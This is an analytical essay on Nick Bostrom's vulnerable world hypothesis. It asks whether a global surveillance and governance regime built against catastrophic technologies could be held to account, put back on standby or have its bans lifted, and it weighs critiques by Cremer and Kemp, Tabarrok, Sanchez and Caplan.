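# Could a global surveillance regime against catastrophic technology be held to account, scaled back or revised?

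## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the regime proposed to meet it

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing and global governance become far stronger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019). He argues that a general defense would require monitoring close enough to stop almost anyone from carrying out a forbidden act, and a global authority able to make every state cooperate. No society has ever had either. Here, "the regime" means the two together.

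Bostrom leaves open whether anyone should build the regime. He offers a reason in favor and thinks its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, but he declines to judge whether it outweighs the dangers. One of several dangers he names is a world government that falls to a pernicious ideology and never again allows anyone to try an alternative. That possibility raises the questions of who could hold an existing regime to account and whether anyone could shrink it or change its rules.

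### Black balls and easy nukes

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way of putting them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of gray. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he thinks people have not been especially careful or wise about technology.

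Bostrom's main illustration imagines that nuclear weapons had been easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have warned his colleagues without spreading the idea. If the government had banned nuclear physics, physicists would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. The authorities would then have had to outlaw glass and seize batteries and magnets. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, the state punishes possession with measures as harsh as execution on the spot, pays informants and raids homes, but many cities are still destroyed. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars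 until the destruction leaves nobody able to assemble a bomb.

The story also gives some idea of what a banned list, the set of capabilities, materials or activities that the regime forbids, might have to contain. People could easily do without nerve gas, but they rely on glass and batteries, and a society that had outlawed these would badly want to know when the ban could be lifted.

### What the hypothesis states

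The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make civilizational devastation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition." Bostrom uses this term for the present world order and defines it by three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make an illegal act virtually impossible, even one that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many people and governments pursue money, power or convenience, while a few people, the "apocalyptic residual," would destroy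 civilization even at high cost to themselves.

An event counts as "devastation" if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade. That share of the population is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 percent or less, and output recovered most of that loss within a few years. Bostrom set the threshold below human extinction because he wanted to know when the losses would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. By this standard even the attacks of September 11, 2001 were, in his words, "insignificantly small-scale," so the regime is not meant for ordinary terrorism or crime.

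Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson was more skeptical in a 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had seen no data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else. He also thought that anyone looking for unfamiliar benefits of stronger governance should look equally hard for unfamiliar harms. His point about data counts against the idea that the world is already growing steadily more vulnerable, but less against the hypothesis itself, because a black ball would be a break in the trend, as the atomic bomb was. In Gulan Media's interview *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), Bostrom judged AI and biotechnology to be "at least a little bit off" from civilization-destroying vulnerability.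 He had said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2024 that a black ball, if there is one, would most likely come from something that intermediate AI makes possible, such as a tool for designing bioweapons.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types, each with a scenario to illustrate it.

- Easy nukes (Type-1): a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilization with it. Ease and destructiveness trade off. If five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear device, the world might get by, but if the same team and the same year yield a pathogen that kills billions, it probably would not.
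- Safe first strike (Type-2a): powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. If one nuclear power could destroy another's arsenal without suffering retaliation, each would have reason to attack out of fear that the other was about to.
- Worse global warming (Type-2b): a great many people each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the harms add up to devastation. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that familiar emissions would raise temperatures by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius.
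- Surprising strangelets (Type-0): a technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning people set off the disaster by accident. The name refers to a physics experiment that turns the planet into an exotic form of matter. A real miscalculation of a milder kind occurred in 1954, when the American Castle Bravo bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons after its designers had predicted six.

Bostrom considers gentler remedies before surveillance and world government. Stopping all technological development would be a catastrophe in its own right. Deterrence fails against people who do not mind dying. Changing people's motives helps less than one might expect, partly because nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to devastate civilization with a given black ball. It could be one or many thousands. If the number is equally likely to fall in any of, say, five orders of magnitude,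 then halving the apocalyptic residual reduces it by only about 0.3 of one order, or 6 percent of the range. Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk by something like 5 or 10 percent.

That leaves policing and global governance, and the four types differ in how much of each they call for.

| Scenario | Monitoring of individuals | Control of states |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Essential, and close to perfect | Needed if any state refuses to monitor its own people |
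| Safe first strike | Of doubtful help, and possibly harmful | Essential |
| Worse global warming | Rarely needed, since officials can penalize polluters afterward | Needed to stop states from free-riding |
| Surprising strangelets | Little help | Some help, if it keeps reckless developers from going ahead where a careful one has held back |

The case for watching everyone, all the time, rests almost entirely on easy nukes. Among the exceptions is a new technology that makes organized crime far more scalable. Only intense social control might then contain that crime, even though the harm would come from ordinary greed. Stronger domestic surveillance could even backfire as a defense against a first strike, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were good at taxing and conscripting their people.

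### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. That would be more than 8,000 people in a world of about 8.2 billion, and nobody knows in advance who they are. He describes a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon to show what catching all of them might involve.

Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a device with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing in real time from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. When the software detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station," an office complex that runs day and night, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag to ask for an explanation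 or a better view, and can also send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. If the wearer ignores repeated warnings to stop, the police may make an arrest. People may take the tag off only where other sensors do the same job, as they do in most indoor spaces and vehicles.

The system has some protections. It blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until investigators need them. Software and human supervisors monitor the freedom officers for abuse. Bostrom offers the system as an illustration and sketches variants. In one, the system sends an anonymized clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities see the identifiable version only if at least ten of those citizens think it deserves a closer look. In another, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. He also mentions "structured transparency," which means arranging an information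 system so that each party learns only what an agreed purpose requires.

Some readers took the freedom tag for a proposal. On Clearer Thinking, Bostrom said he picked the name to stress the device's Orwellian character. He said he instinctively sympathizes with people who defy the state, but on reflection is closer to agnostic about whether such monitoring would make the future better or worse.

The technology is closer to existing than it was in 2019. Governments have been able to record phone calls on a large scale for decades, but they needed human analysts to go through what each person said, which limited how many people they could examine. AI removes much of that limit. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarianism, describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labor of surveillance at scale. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026), the security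 technologist Bruce Schneier describes a newer capability, which lets people ask an AI questions about video footage in ordinary language and get answers.

Price is still an obstacle, though a shrinking one. Bostrom calculated that monitoring everyone in the world at about $140 per person per year would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, estimates that analyzing video with a model like Google's Gemini costs roughly 10 cents an hour. Continuous monitoring would then cost $876 per person per year, about six times Bostrom's figure, not including tags or officers. A design that used cheap software first and saved the expensive model for doubtful cases would cost less. Bostrom adds that at $140 the system would plausibly pay for itself through ordinary law enforcement, even without counting any catastrophe it prevented. A system that governments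 built against mass destruction would therefore have everyday uses from the start, and people who came to rely on those uses would have a reason to keep it.

The paper also discusses a harsher measure than the tags. Bostrom supposes that after a few major cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, that ratio would put about 800,000 innocent people in prison worldwide.

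### The authority over states

National monitoring fails if one country stays out. If a single person could make a pathogen that would kill billions, a state that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everyone else, however well it governed otherwise. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that harbors pirates and terrorists. Effective global governance would compel it to join. The global authority could guard against a nuclear first strike by ordering every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and sending inspectors to make sure that nobody rebuilt them. It might also keep its own arsenal in case someone did.

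In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a 2021 essay for general readers, Bostrom and van der Merwe define effective global governance as a world order with one decision-making entity. This could be a world government, a sufficiently powerful single state or a very robust system of cooperation between states, and they take no position on which is best. In the original paper, Bostrom goes further and says that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, a dominant superpower that could impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency would be enough, and its means need not be fully legitimate. The hypothesis therefore doesn't require the authority to answer to anyone, so anyone who wants accountability has to argue for it on other grounds and add it to the design.

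*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about the consequences of very rapid AI progress, describes two ways a global government could arise. One country or coalition might become much more powerful than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers might agree to stronger governance to manage the technology. Under an agreement, the founding states could at least bargain over how to check and amend the arrangement. Either government's constitution might last for an extremely long time, because there would be no rival states and AI could help entrench its terms.

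### When a vulnerability closes

Whether the regime would have to last that long depends on how vulnerabilities end. In the easy nukes scenario, the vulnerability begins when someone discovers the simple method and ends when defenders can affordably keep nuclear explosions from causing unacceptable damage, or when society loses the ability to make the bombs. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Stabilizing a vulnerability does not close it. If everyone wore a tag, the world would be stable, but the bomb would be as easy to build as before, and the danger would return as soon as the tags came off.

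A regime that exists to contain one known technology has a natural end point. If the threat is an engineered virus, good enough vaccines and air filters might close the vulnerability and remove the reason for the monitoring. But Bostrom is mainly concerned with what would give civilization a general ability to survive black balls, including those nobody has discovered yet. He suggests that this capacity might have to exist in advance, mostly unused, because the warning could be as short as hours or days. A regime with that purpose has no obvious end point, because no defensive invention can show that no black balls remain. As long as research continues, the operators can say with some justification that the next one may be close.

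### Accountability, scaling back and list revision

Any regime of this kind raises three separate questions: whether anyone can find and correct misuse (accountability), whether anyone can reduce or end the regime's powers (scaling back), and whether bans can be removed from the list as well as added (list revision).

Secrecy complicates all three. In the easy nukes story, the government cannot explain its ban on physics without revealing the method, so the public has to trust that the ban is needed. The journalist Howard Morland objected to this kind of secrecy in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* published his account of how the hydrogen bomb works. He argued that letting a few designated experts declare subjects off-limits helped the nuclear establishment carry on as usual.

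A surveillance regime could hold its officers to account for misuse and still have no way to lift a ban that is no longer needed. Suppose the Panopticon is enforcing the ban on glass. Software and supervisors watch every freedom officer, and they catch the one who spies on a former wife and the one who takes bribes. Then engineers find a cheap way to neutralize the homemade bombs. If an officer later arrests a man for keeping a window pane, the supervisors will find nothing wrong, because glass is still banned and the officer followed the rules. Bostrom's vignette includes people whose job is to catch bad officers, but it mentions nobody who could lift the ban or switch off the tags. The closest he comes to a standard for what to ban is his remark that the hypothesis supports suppressing only what a very large supermajority very strongly disapproves of. He does not say who would measure that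 disapproval, or what would happen to a ban after the public had changed its mind.

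## The case for building the capacity early, with safeguards

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for a black ball to appear and still have enough time to build a universal monitoring regime to contain it. Waiting might appeal to someone who dislikes such monitoring but would accept it as a last resort, because it would spare people decades under a system that the world might never need.

### Why waiting might fail

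A system like the High-tech Panopticon would take many years to build and make reliable, and winning political support would take more time. In a bad case, however, the authorities would have only hours or days to bring in intense social control. Bostrom imagines that a leading biology laboratory published a paper last week, and that a blogger seeking page views is now uploading a post explaining how anyone could use the result for mass destruction.

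Agreement between states can take decades. Governments have to explain why they need an arrangement, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions. By the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. The deadline for acting might even pass while people still denied the danger, or while officials could not explain it without revealing how to cause it.

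Bostrom's main historical evidence is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them. Scrapping most of their weapons would have cut the risk substantially and saved trillions of dollars, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom thinks it would be unwise to count on a greater danger producing agreement, since a black ball might also give states stronger reasons to cheat or stay out. He acknowledges that states did cooperate under the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

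The argument for starting early is stronger for the authority over states than for the monitoring. Bostrom sees a faster and steadier trend toward states watching their own citizens than toward effective global governance. *From Democracies to Autocracies* describes how AI has sharply reduced the labor that surveillance requires, so a government starting from today's cameras and phones might need less time to build a monitoring system than Bostrom assumed in 2019. It would still have to make the system dependable and persuade people to accept it.

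Even if the regime is built early, some work has to wait for the emergency, because nobody can prepare software to recognize the early steps of a method that nobody has thought of. When the blogger's post appears, someone has to add the method to the banned list within hours and update the software to detect its early steps, so the regime needs a very fast way to add bans. The timing argument does not justify an equally fast way to remove them, because leaving a useless ban in place for another year would not cause a catastrophe.

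### Standby mode

Bostrom suggests that a society could develop the ability to monitor everyone and intercept them in real time, but keep it in standby mode at first, using it well below its full extent. He described a much smaller version of the idea in April 2019, in a conversation with Chris Anderson, the head of TED. In the transcript on Amara, a subtitling site, he agrees that it would be desirable for laboratories to send their DNA designs to perhaps four or five places in the world instead of owning synthesis machines. The authorities would then have a few choke points to use if needed.

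A full monitoring system on standby would be more dangerous, and Bostrom admits that it may make oppression more likely. He quotes a 2013 warning from the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in people's homes that the authorities could activate only with a warrant. Even if the authorities followed the law scrupulously for many years, the cameras would be hard to get rid of, and too powerful in the hands of anyone who later misused them out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism," meaning that it could be used for oppression as soon as someone chose to do so.

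Control of a dormant system can change hands quickly. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that at one point during the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the coup's leaders held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases. They could hardly have used nuclear weapons to govern Moscow, but a standby surveillance system would have helped them find and arrest their opponents.

### A calm project or a panicked one

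Bostrom's first reply to the worry about totalitarianism is that a well-intentioned project begun in a calm period might lower the risk by pre-empting a worse one begun in a crisis. Frightened governments move fast. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, Cremer and Kemp (2021) point out that the United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks in 2001, and that its provisions broadly underpin the country's surveillance network. Bostrom also thinks that a society could drift into near-total monitoring without any crisis, because people find it convenient or want to stop crimes such as child abuse. In that case, perhaps nobody would have designed safeguards for the system as a whole.

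The strength of Bostrom's reply depends on how likely a panicked project would otherwise be. Bostrom gives no figures, but invented ones can illustrate the comparison. Suppose a standby system has a 0.5 percent chance each year of becoming an instrument of tyranny, or about 39 percent over a century. If a panicked project is otherwise certain to begin during that century, and half of such projects end in tyranny, the standby system is safer, because 39 percent is less than 50. But if the chance of a panicked project is only one in ten, the risk of tyranny without the standby system is 5 percent, and the standby system's accumulated risk exceeds that after a little over ten years. A reliable way to end the system would make Bostrom's reply much stronger, because the risk would stop accumulating once the system ended.

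The comparison also assumes that the careful project would replace the panicked one, but a panicked government might take over the careful project. Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex," in which governments respond to a disaster by using emergency powers to reassert their authority and shield it from view. They argue that mass panic is a myth but that elites do panic. Panicked officials would already have the careful project's tags available to use.

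Bostrom also argues, without relying on pre-emption, that even if the project raised the risk of totalitarianism on balance, the increase might be worth accepting in return for a general ability to survive threats like easy nukes, or for other benefits of very effective policing. That trade-off looks much worse if the resulting tyranny would be permanent than if people could expect to overthrow it within a generation.

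### What the argument supports

Bostrom calls his argument a pro tanto reason, one that counts in favor of something without settling the matter. He says little about the difficulties of building the regime and almost nothing about its potential downsides, but he warns readers not to infer that he considers the objections weak. The downsides he does mention are serious. Despots could use the monitoring to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life. Leaders with such powers might also become more prone to foolish decisions. In the worst case he considers, a ruler with an AI police force could kill much of the population without fear of revolt, though he expects the same technology would often weaken the motive to do so.

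He also limits what the argument supports. Within a country, it supports the ability to suppress, with extreme reliability, only acts that a very large supermajority of the population very strongly disapproves of. He adds that the same should hold for "power-weighted domestic stakeholders," which seems to mean that the opinions of powerful people and groups count for more. Between countries, the argument covers only problems that would otherwise end in devastation, such as great-power wars and arms races in weapons of mass destruction. It gives no direct support to a world authority that makes states cooperate on many other issues.

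The supermajority limit works for the final act of destruction, such as blowing up a city, because almost everyone disapproves of it. The limit is harder to apply to a list of banned items, which may have to include a weapon's ingredients. If glass were one of them, people would not object to it until they learned how it could be used, and officials could not hold an informed vote on banning it without revealing how to make the weapon. They would have to infer that people would support the ban if they knew the reason for it.

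Cameras and software that could catch a bomb maker could also catch a dissident. Operators could use them against an activity that only 51 percent of people opposed, or that only the ruler opposed. Bostrom's limit would not be built into the equipment, so keeping the system within it would require separate rules and someone able to enforce them against the operators.

### The dispute over whether he recommends the regime

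After the TED conversation, the technology news site Futurism reported that Bostrom had suggested "we lean into mass government surveillance." Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, reported that he had argued in favor of it, in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. But the same article includes Bostrom's own account, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and observes what a general capacity to survive black balls would require.

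His remarks on stage fit that account. In the Amara transcript, he interrupts a discussion of world government to stress the "huge downsides" and "massive risks" of both halves of the regime. He disagrees when Anderson says that carrying on without restraint is no longer an option. He calls it a very tempting option that might work, though it would leave civilization exposed to a black ball.

Cremer and Kemp are unconvinced. They describe extreme policing and surveillance as Bostrom's "preferred solution" and say that his writings contain clear policy recommendations. They cite the "Policy Implications" box at the front of the paper, where Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with easy-nukes inventions would require real-time worldwide surveillance, in some scenarios in place before the invention. They also cite the end of the popular essay, where Bostrom and van der Merwe tell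 readers with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes in those areas might be the only way to stabilize civilization.

Calling the surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution" overstates what he wrote. The statement in the box describes what a goal would require, and the essay asks influential readers to consider a possibility. The box's direct advice includes using times of relative peace to build stronger ways of resolving international disputes, but not building the surveillance. Toward the end of the paper, Bostrom says that anyone who set out to protect civilization from black balls might prudently start with partial measures, such as closer oversight of biotechnology.

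Cremer and Kemp have a stronger case when they worry that the work could give aspiring autocrats grounds for subverting democratic institutions. An official repeating a conditional claim from under the heading "Policy Implications" can easily drop the condition, as the press did within days of the TED conversation. An official who cited the paper as authority for building the regime would also be relying on an author who had deliberately left out most of the objections.

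### What the paper says about correcting mistakes

Bostrom's safeguards deal mainly with misuse. Besides the human and automated checks on freedom officers, he suggests a form of structured transparency in which the system can operate only with the permission of several independent parties. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that does its official job well and is also "somewhat resistant" to subversion, but he leaves open whether anyone could achieve this in practice.

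Read literally, a rule that the system needs several parties' permission to operate would let any one of them end the regime by withdrawing consent. It would also let one corrupt or stubborn party leave everyone unprotected, which is hard to accept when warning times are short. Cremer and Kemp point out that the threat of sudden war served to justify giving one person, the American president, the ability to launch a nuclear attack. A surveillance system that had to respond within hours would allow more time for consultation than a missile attack, but its designers would face the same temptation to reduce the number of people who could refuse permission.

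In a footnote, Bostrom lists ways even a well-intentioned project could go wrong. People might subvert it while putting it into practice, or it might have bugs or institutional flaws that become apparent only after a period of normal operation. The second danger is a particular problem for standby mode, because a system that is rarely used gets little normal operation. If the software wrongly flagged each of 8.2 billion tag wearers once a year, the freedom officers would receive about 22 million false alarms a day, and they might discover this only after switching the system on in an emergency. Trials on volunteers or in a single city could reveal some of the flaws, but realistic trials would mean using some of the powers that standby mode is supposed to hold back.

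Existing surveillance gives little reason to expect that the system would work the first time. Cremer and Kemp find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. This record does not prove that the Panopticon would fail, since it would be far more intrusive than any American program.

The same footnote raises a problem that no internal safeguard could solve. Even if the system worked as intended and stayed uncorrupted, it might inspire other governments to build versions without its democratic protections. They could easily find suppliers in the international market for surveillance technology that *From Democracies to Autocracies* describes.

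The supervisors also could not restrain a captured government, because it would write the rules they enforce. Bostrom fears that such a capture could end political progress. Even without a takeover, a government so remote from the people it ruled might become rigid or drift away from the public interest.

### What the paper leaves out

In a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, Maxwell Tabarrok objects that Bostrom's paper offers no mechanism to make the regime use its power judiciously through the dangerous period and "then reliably step down." He thinks such powers would be extremely difficult to take back. Whether or not he is right, the paper leaves several matters undecided.

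- It names nobody who could return the system to standby once an emergency had passed. Bostrom discusses how quickly the authorities might have to switch on intense control, but not how they would switch it off.
- It names nobody with the authority to end the regime altogether. The independent parties might be able to do so by refusing permission, but Bostrom does not say who they are, how anyone would choose or replace them, or whether their permission would ever expire.
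- It sets no standard of evidence for ending the regime. Someone has to decide whether a vaccine or a filter is good enough to close a vulnerability. The people who know the most about the threat may be the ones running the monitoring, and they may have to keep the evidence secret.
- It provides no procedure for lifting a ban. The supermajority limit might justify lifting one after opinion had changed, but Bostrom does not say whether a person under a ban could demand a review.

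Bostrom was working out what it would take to stabilize a vulnerable world, which did not require him to write rules for governing it. Anyone who acted on the timing argument, though, would urgently need such rules. Starting early would at least give them a chance to settle the rules for ending the regime before anyone was frightened, and before anyone knew which industries a ban would hurt or which officials would owe their jobs to the monitoring. This is perhaps the best reason to build the capacity calmly rather than in a panic, but it applies only if the builders write those rules before they switch anything on.

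### A regime imposed by one superpower

Rules for ending the regime would be harder to obtain if one dominant superpower had imposed it in an emergency, possibly by means not fully legitimate. Bostrom counts such a regime as sufficient for the purposes of his vulnerable world hypothesis, though he allows that being able to use only legitimate means may be attractive for other reasons.

Imposing a surveillance regime may be faster than negotiating one. Bostrom notes that if one actor were powerful enough to impose its will on everyone else, a weak or latent form of global governance would presumably exist already. If a pathogen could kill billions of people next week, a regime imposed without proper consent might well be better than none.

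A regime imposed by a superpower would be harder to hold to account than a negotiated one. States that negotiate can hold out for inspection rights, a vote on the banned list or an expiry date, while those that submit to a superpower have little to bargain with, and less once it has disarmed them. The safeguard of several independent parties would also be weaker, because it protects people only if each party can refuse, and a foreign agency whose government depends on the superpower may not be able to. Bostrom's supermajority limit is also unclear here. He phrases it in terms of domestic stakeholders, which makes sense for a state policing its own people, but he does not say whose disapproval would count if a foreign power did the policing.

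The superpower would also be the judge in its own case, deciding whether the emergency was dire enough to act on and, later, whether it was over. Cremer and Kemp observe that those who create the greatest technological hazards, such as powerful states, military industries and enormous technology firms, often also control surveillance. A superpower with an advanced weapons program could inspect every other country's laboratories without having its own inspected.

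If the superpower were a democracy, its courts, legislature and voters might still restrain it, but they would represent only a fraction of the people under the regime, about 4 percent in the case of the United States. The superpower's dominance might also fade, which would end the regime without anyone deciding that it was safe to end it. Countries could then stop monitoring their citizens even if the bomb were still easy to build. It might be better if the superpower submitted its emergency scheme to the other states for approval once the immediate danger had passed, and gave them a say in its rules. The paper does not propose this, and a superpower that was already getting its way would have little reason to offer it.

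## The case that such powers would not be handed back

A superpower that had imposed a surveillance regime would have little reason to give it up. Skeptics think the same would be true of well-meaning governments that had built one with care. Bostrom quotes one of these skeptics, Julian Sanchez, who warned about home cameras that could be activated only with a warrant.

### A system that outlasts its builders

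In June 2013, Sanchez wrote about the US National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Two fellow libertarians, Roger Pilon and Richard Epstein, had defended the program and challenged critics to name a single abuse in 12 years. Sanchez replied on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the program was so secret that officials had removed even passing allusions to it from public audits. But the Justice Department's inspector general had examined how the FBI obtained phone records and found "widespread and serious" misuse, including false statements to the court that oversees such requests and attempts by superiors to cover up violations.

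Sanchez thought people should ask whether a surveillance system gives the state too much power relative to citizens, even if they have no complaint about how officials are using it now. People would miss this problem if they judged each search separately, because many searches without a warrant would do more good than harm.

The same dispute shows how officials can stretch a legal limit without changing the law. The Patriot Act let the government demand records "relevant to an investigation." The FBI's director explained the government's theory that everyone's phone records qualified because some would plausibly be relevant to a future investigation. James Sensenbrenner, who helped write the law, protested that Congress had meant targeted requests. Officials could reinterpret the limits of a global surveillance regime in the same way, even if it were confined on paper to acts that nearly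 everyone abhors.

Theamount of surveillance depends on how much work it takes as well as on what the law allows. Sanchez made that argument in Cato Unbound's *Architecture Matters* (2010), which quotes a phone company manager whose firm had given the police a web page for locating phones by GPS. The police made 8 million requests in about 13 months, or roughly 20,000 a day, far more than the manager's staff could have handled by hand. One investigation can generate many requests, so the number of people tracked may have been much smaller, but the web page made searches on this scale possible. In a finished Panopticon, one more search would take almost no work.

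Salon's *Turnkey totalitarianism* (2013), whose title contains the phrase Bostrom later used for a system on standby, praised Sanchez's post. It concluded that even people who trust the current government might not trust the next one. Sanchez says the cameras would be difficult to dismantle but doesn't explain why. A later government could presumably take them down if it wanted to, though Maxwell Tabarrok offers a reason it might not want to.

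### Staying in power as a condition of the job

In his 2022 essay, Tabarrok argues that the regime would probably increase the risk of catastrophe, leaving aside its effects on liberty. He draws on instrumental convergence, the idea from AI safety that agents with very different goals have reason to seek some of the same things, such as power, because these help with almost any goal. A government that must prevent every catastrophe has to be in power when each one threatens, so holding on to power becomes part of its job. Tabarrok thinks this would reward it for behaving badly in several ways.

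A global surveillance regime would have reason to crush dissent. Tabarrok guesses that at least 15 percent of the population would strongly resent and resist strict control. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills 15 percent of the population or more, so a regime that killed its opponents could cause the kind of disaster it was set up to prevent. The regime might also blame unpopular groups for economic hardship.

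A global surveillance regime would have reason to halt technological progress, because growth creates powerful newcomers. Tabarrok gives the example of feudal Europe, where custom, religion and family ties kept the great landholders loyal for centuries. Then merchants and industrialists grew rich and demanded political influence. A government with the authority to ban dangerous inventions could also ban those that might enrich its future rivals.

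A global surveillance regime would also have reason to keep the most dangerous weapons for itself. Tabarrok expects it to go beyond the nuclear arsenal that Bostrom mentions and search for black balls, technologies that could destroy civilization, to stay ahead of everyone it governs. Even if war between states were abolished, these weapons could be used in civil wars, some of which have been among the deadliest wars in history.

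Tabarrok argues that nothing would keep such a regime loyal to its mandate. The government Bostrom describes could prevent catastrophes, but it might use its powers for something else. Tabarrok observes that economists have known for centuries that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet almost every country pays them because a small, politically active group benefits. A world government could spread the cost of such favors over billions more people, so each person would have less reason to object. It would also have more layers of bureaucracy than a national government, and each vote would count for less. Any faction that captured it could let billions of people die and still benefit overall.

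### Which premises survive

The premise that the regime must stay in power is strong if its mandate covers catastrophic technologies not yet discovered, and weaker if it exists to contain one known virus. An institution can also last while its leaders change, as many countries have kept an army through dozens of changes of government. Tabarrok therefore needs a further reason to think the rulers would entrench themselves.

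Officials might keep these powers without any bad motives. Suppose loyal officials think there is a 1 percent chance that the danger persists, and that if it does, ending the monitoring would let someone kill 1.2 billion people. The expected loss from ending it is 12 million lives. The officials judge that this outweighs complaints about privacy, so they keep the system for another year, then repeat the calculation and reach the same result. Tabarrok argues along similar lines that such a government could not tolerate any slack in its control of technology. The calculation omits the chance that the regime itself will become tyrannical. Including it might change the result, but the officials would have to estimate the odds of their own corruption.

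The claims about killing dissenters and scapegoating minorities depend on the state being badly designed. Most people who resent a government never rebel against it, and a state with elections and independent courts can tolerate many angry citizens. Tabarrok's 15 percent is a guess, and he acknowledges that none of the past atrocities he has in mind quite reached Bostrom's threshold. A commenter under the essay doubted that rulers with very powerful AI would bother to execute people who could not threaten them. Tabarrok replied that Bostrom's paper mentions AI only as a tool for analyzing the recordings.

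The premise about weapons is only partly right. A regime that can force every state to comply needs superior force, so its design requires some concentration of weapons. The claim that it would search for new black balls is more doubtful, because a government that has already disarmed its rivals gains less from inventing something worse. Even a decent state would probably have an incentive to freeze technology, but growth also brings rulers revenue and popularity. How much they would lose by stopping it depends partly on whether they have competitors.

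Tabarrok's example of farm subsidies shows that governments neglect the general interest when a small group profits, but not that they fail at everything. Rulers who could die in a pandemic have a personal stake in preventing one, but that stake would give them no reason to give up the monitoring after stopping the virus.

### The exchange over temporary powers

Another commenter made the most important objection to Tabarrok's argument. Humanity may be in, or about to enter, a "time of perils" in which the risk of catastrophe is unusually high but will later fall for reasons unrelated to surveillance. If so, it could make sense to monitor and police particular activities very closely for a limited time. The commenter added that a properly designed authority would aim at what was best overall and would not confuse its own survival with the public good.

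Tabarrok answered that this works only if there is a reliable way to take the powers back, and he thought Bostrom had not supplied one. He writes in the essay that no known institution with this kind of power has ever proved immune to capture by narrower interests, even temporarily.

The commenter is right that supporting strong powers does not commit anyone to permanent ones, and nobody has proved that a reliable exit is impossible. But the objection depends on the authority being properly designed, and Tabarrok was asking what that design would be. Governments have ended some emergency powers, usually when there were courts, legislatures, armies and foreign governments that the emergency authority did not control. A worldwide regime would face no foreign governments, and it might take over some of the other checks too.

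### Why the loss of rival states matters

The economist Bryan Caplan considered how rivals affect a tyranny in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. In excerpts from a draft he posted on Econlib (2005), he observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Nazi Germany lasted less than 13 years before war destroyed it. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let its people return to relatively normal lives after Mao died. Caplan asks whether totalitarian governments are bound to be short-lived or whether the world has just been lucky.

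Caplan bases his answer on succession, because a totalitarian government outlives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in the system. If the government shielded them from foreign ideas, the country would fall dangerously behind its rivals, but if it exposed them to the outside world to keep up, some would lose faith. A world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate its future leaders with little harm to itself. Caplan therefore names movement toward world government as the great political danger, and anything that helps solve the succession problem as the great technological danger.

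Foreign countries also give people somewhere to go. In an essay for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin warns that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" against it. A reader commenting on Caplan's excerpts added that, without other countries, nobody would have an example of something better. Both arguments fit the regime well, since it would deliberately leave no country unmonitored.

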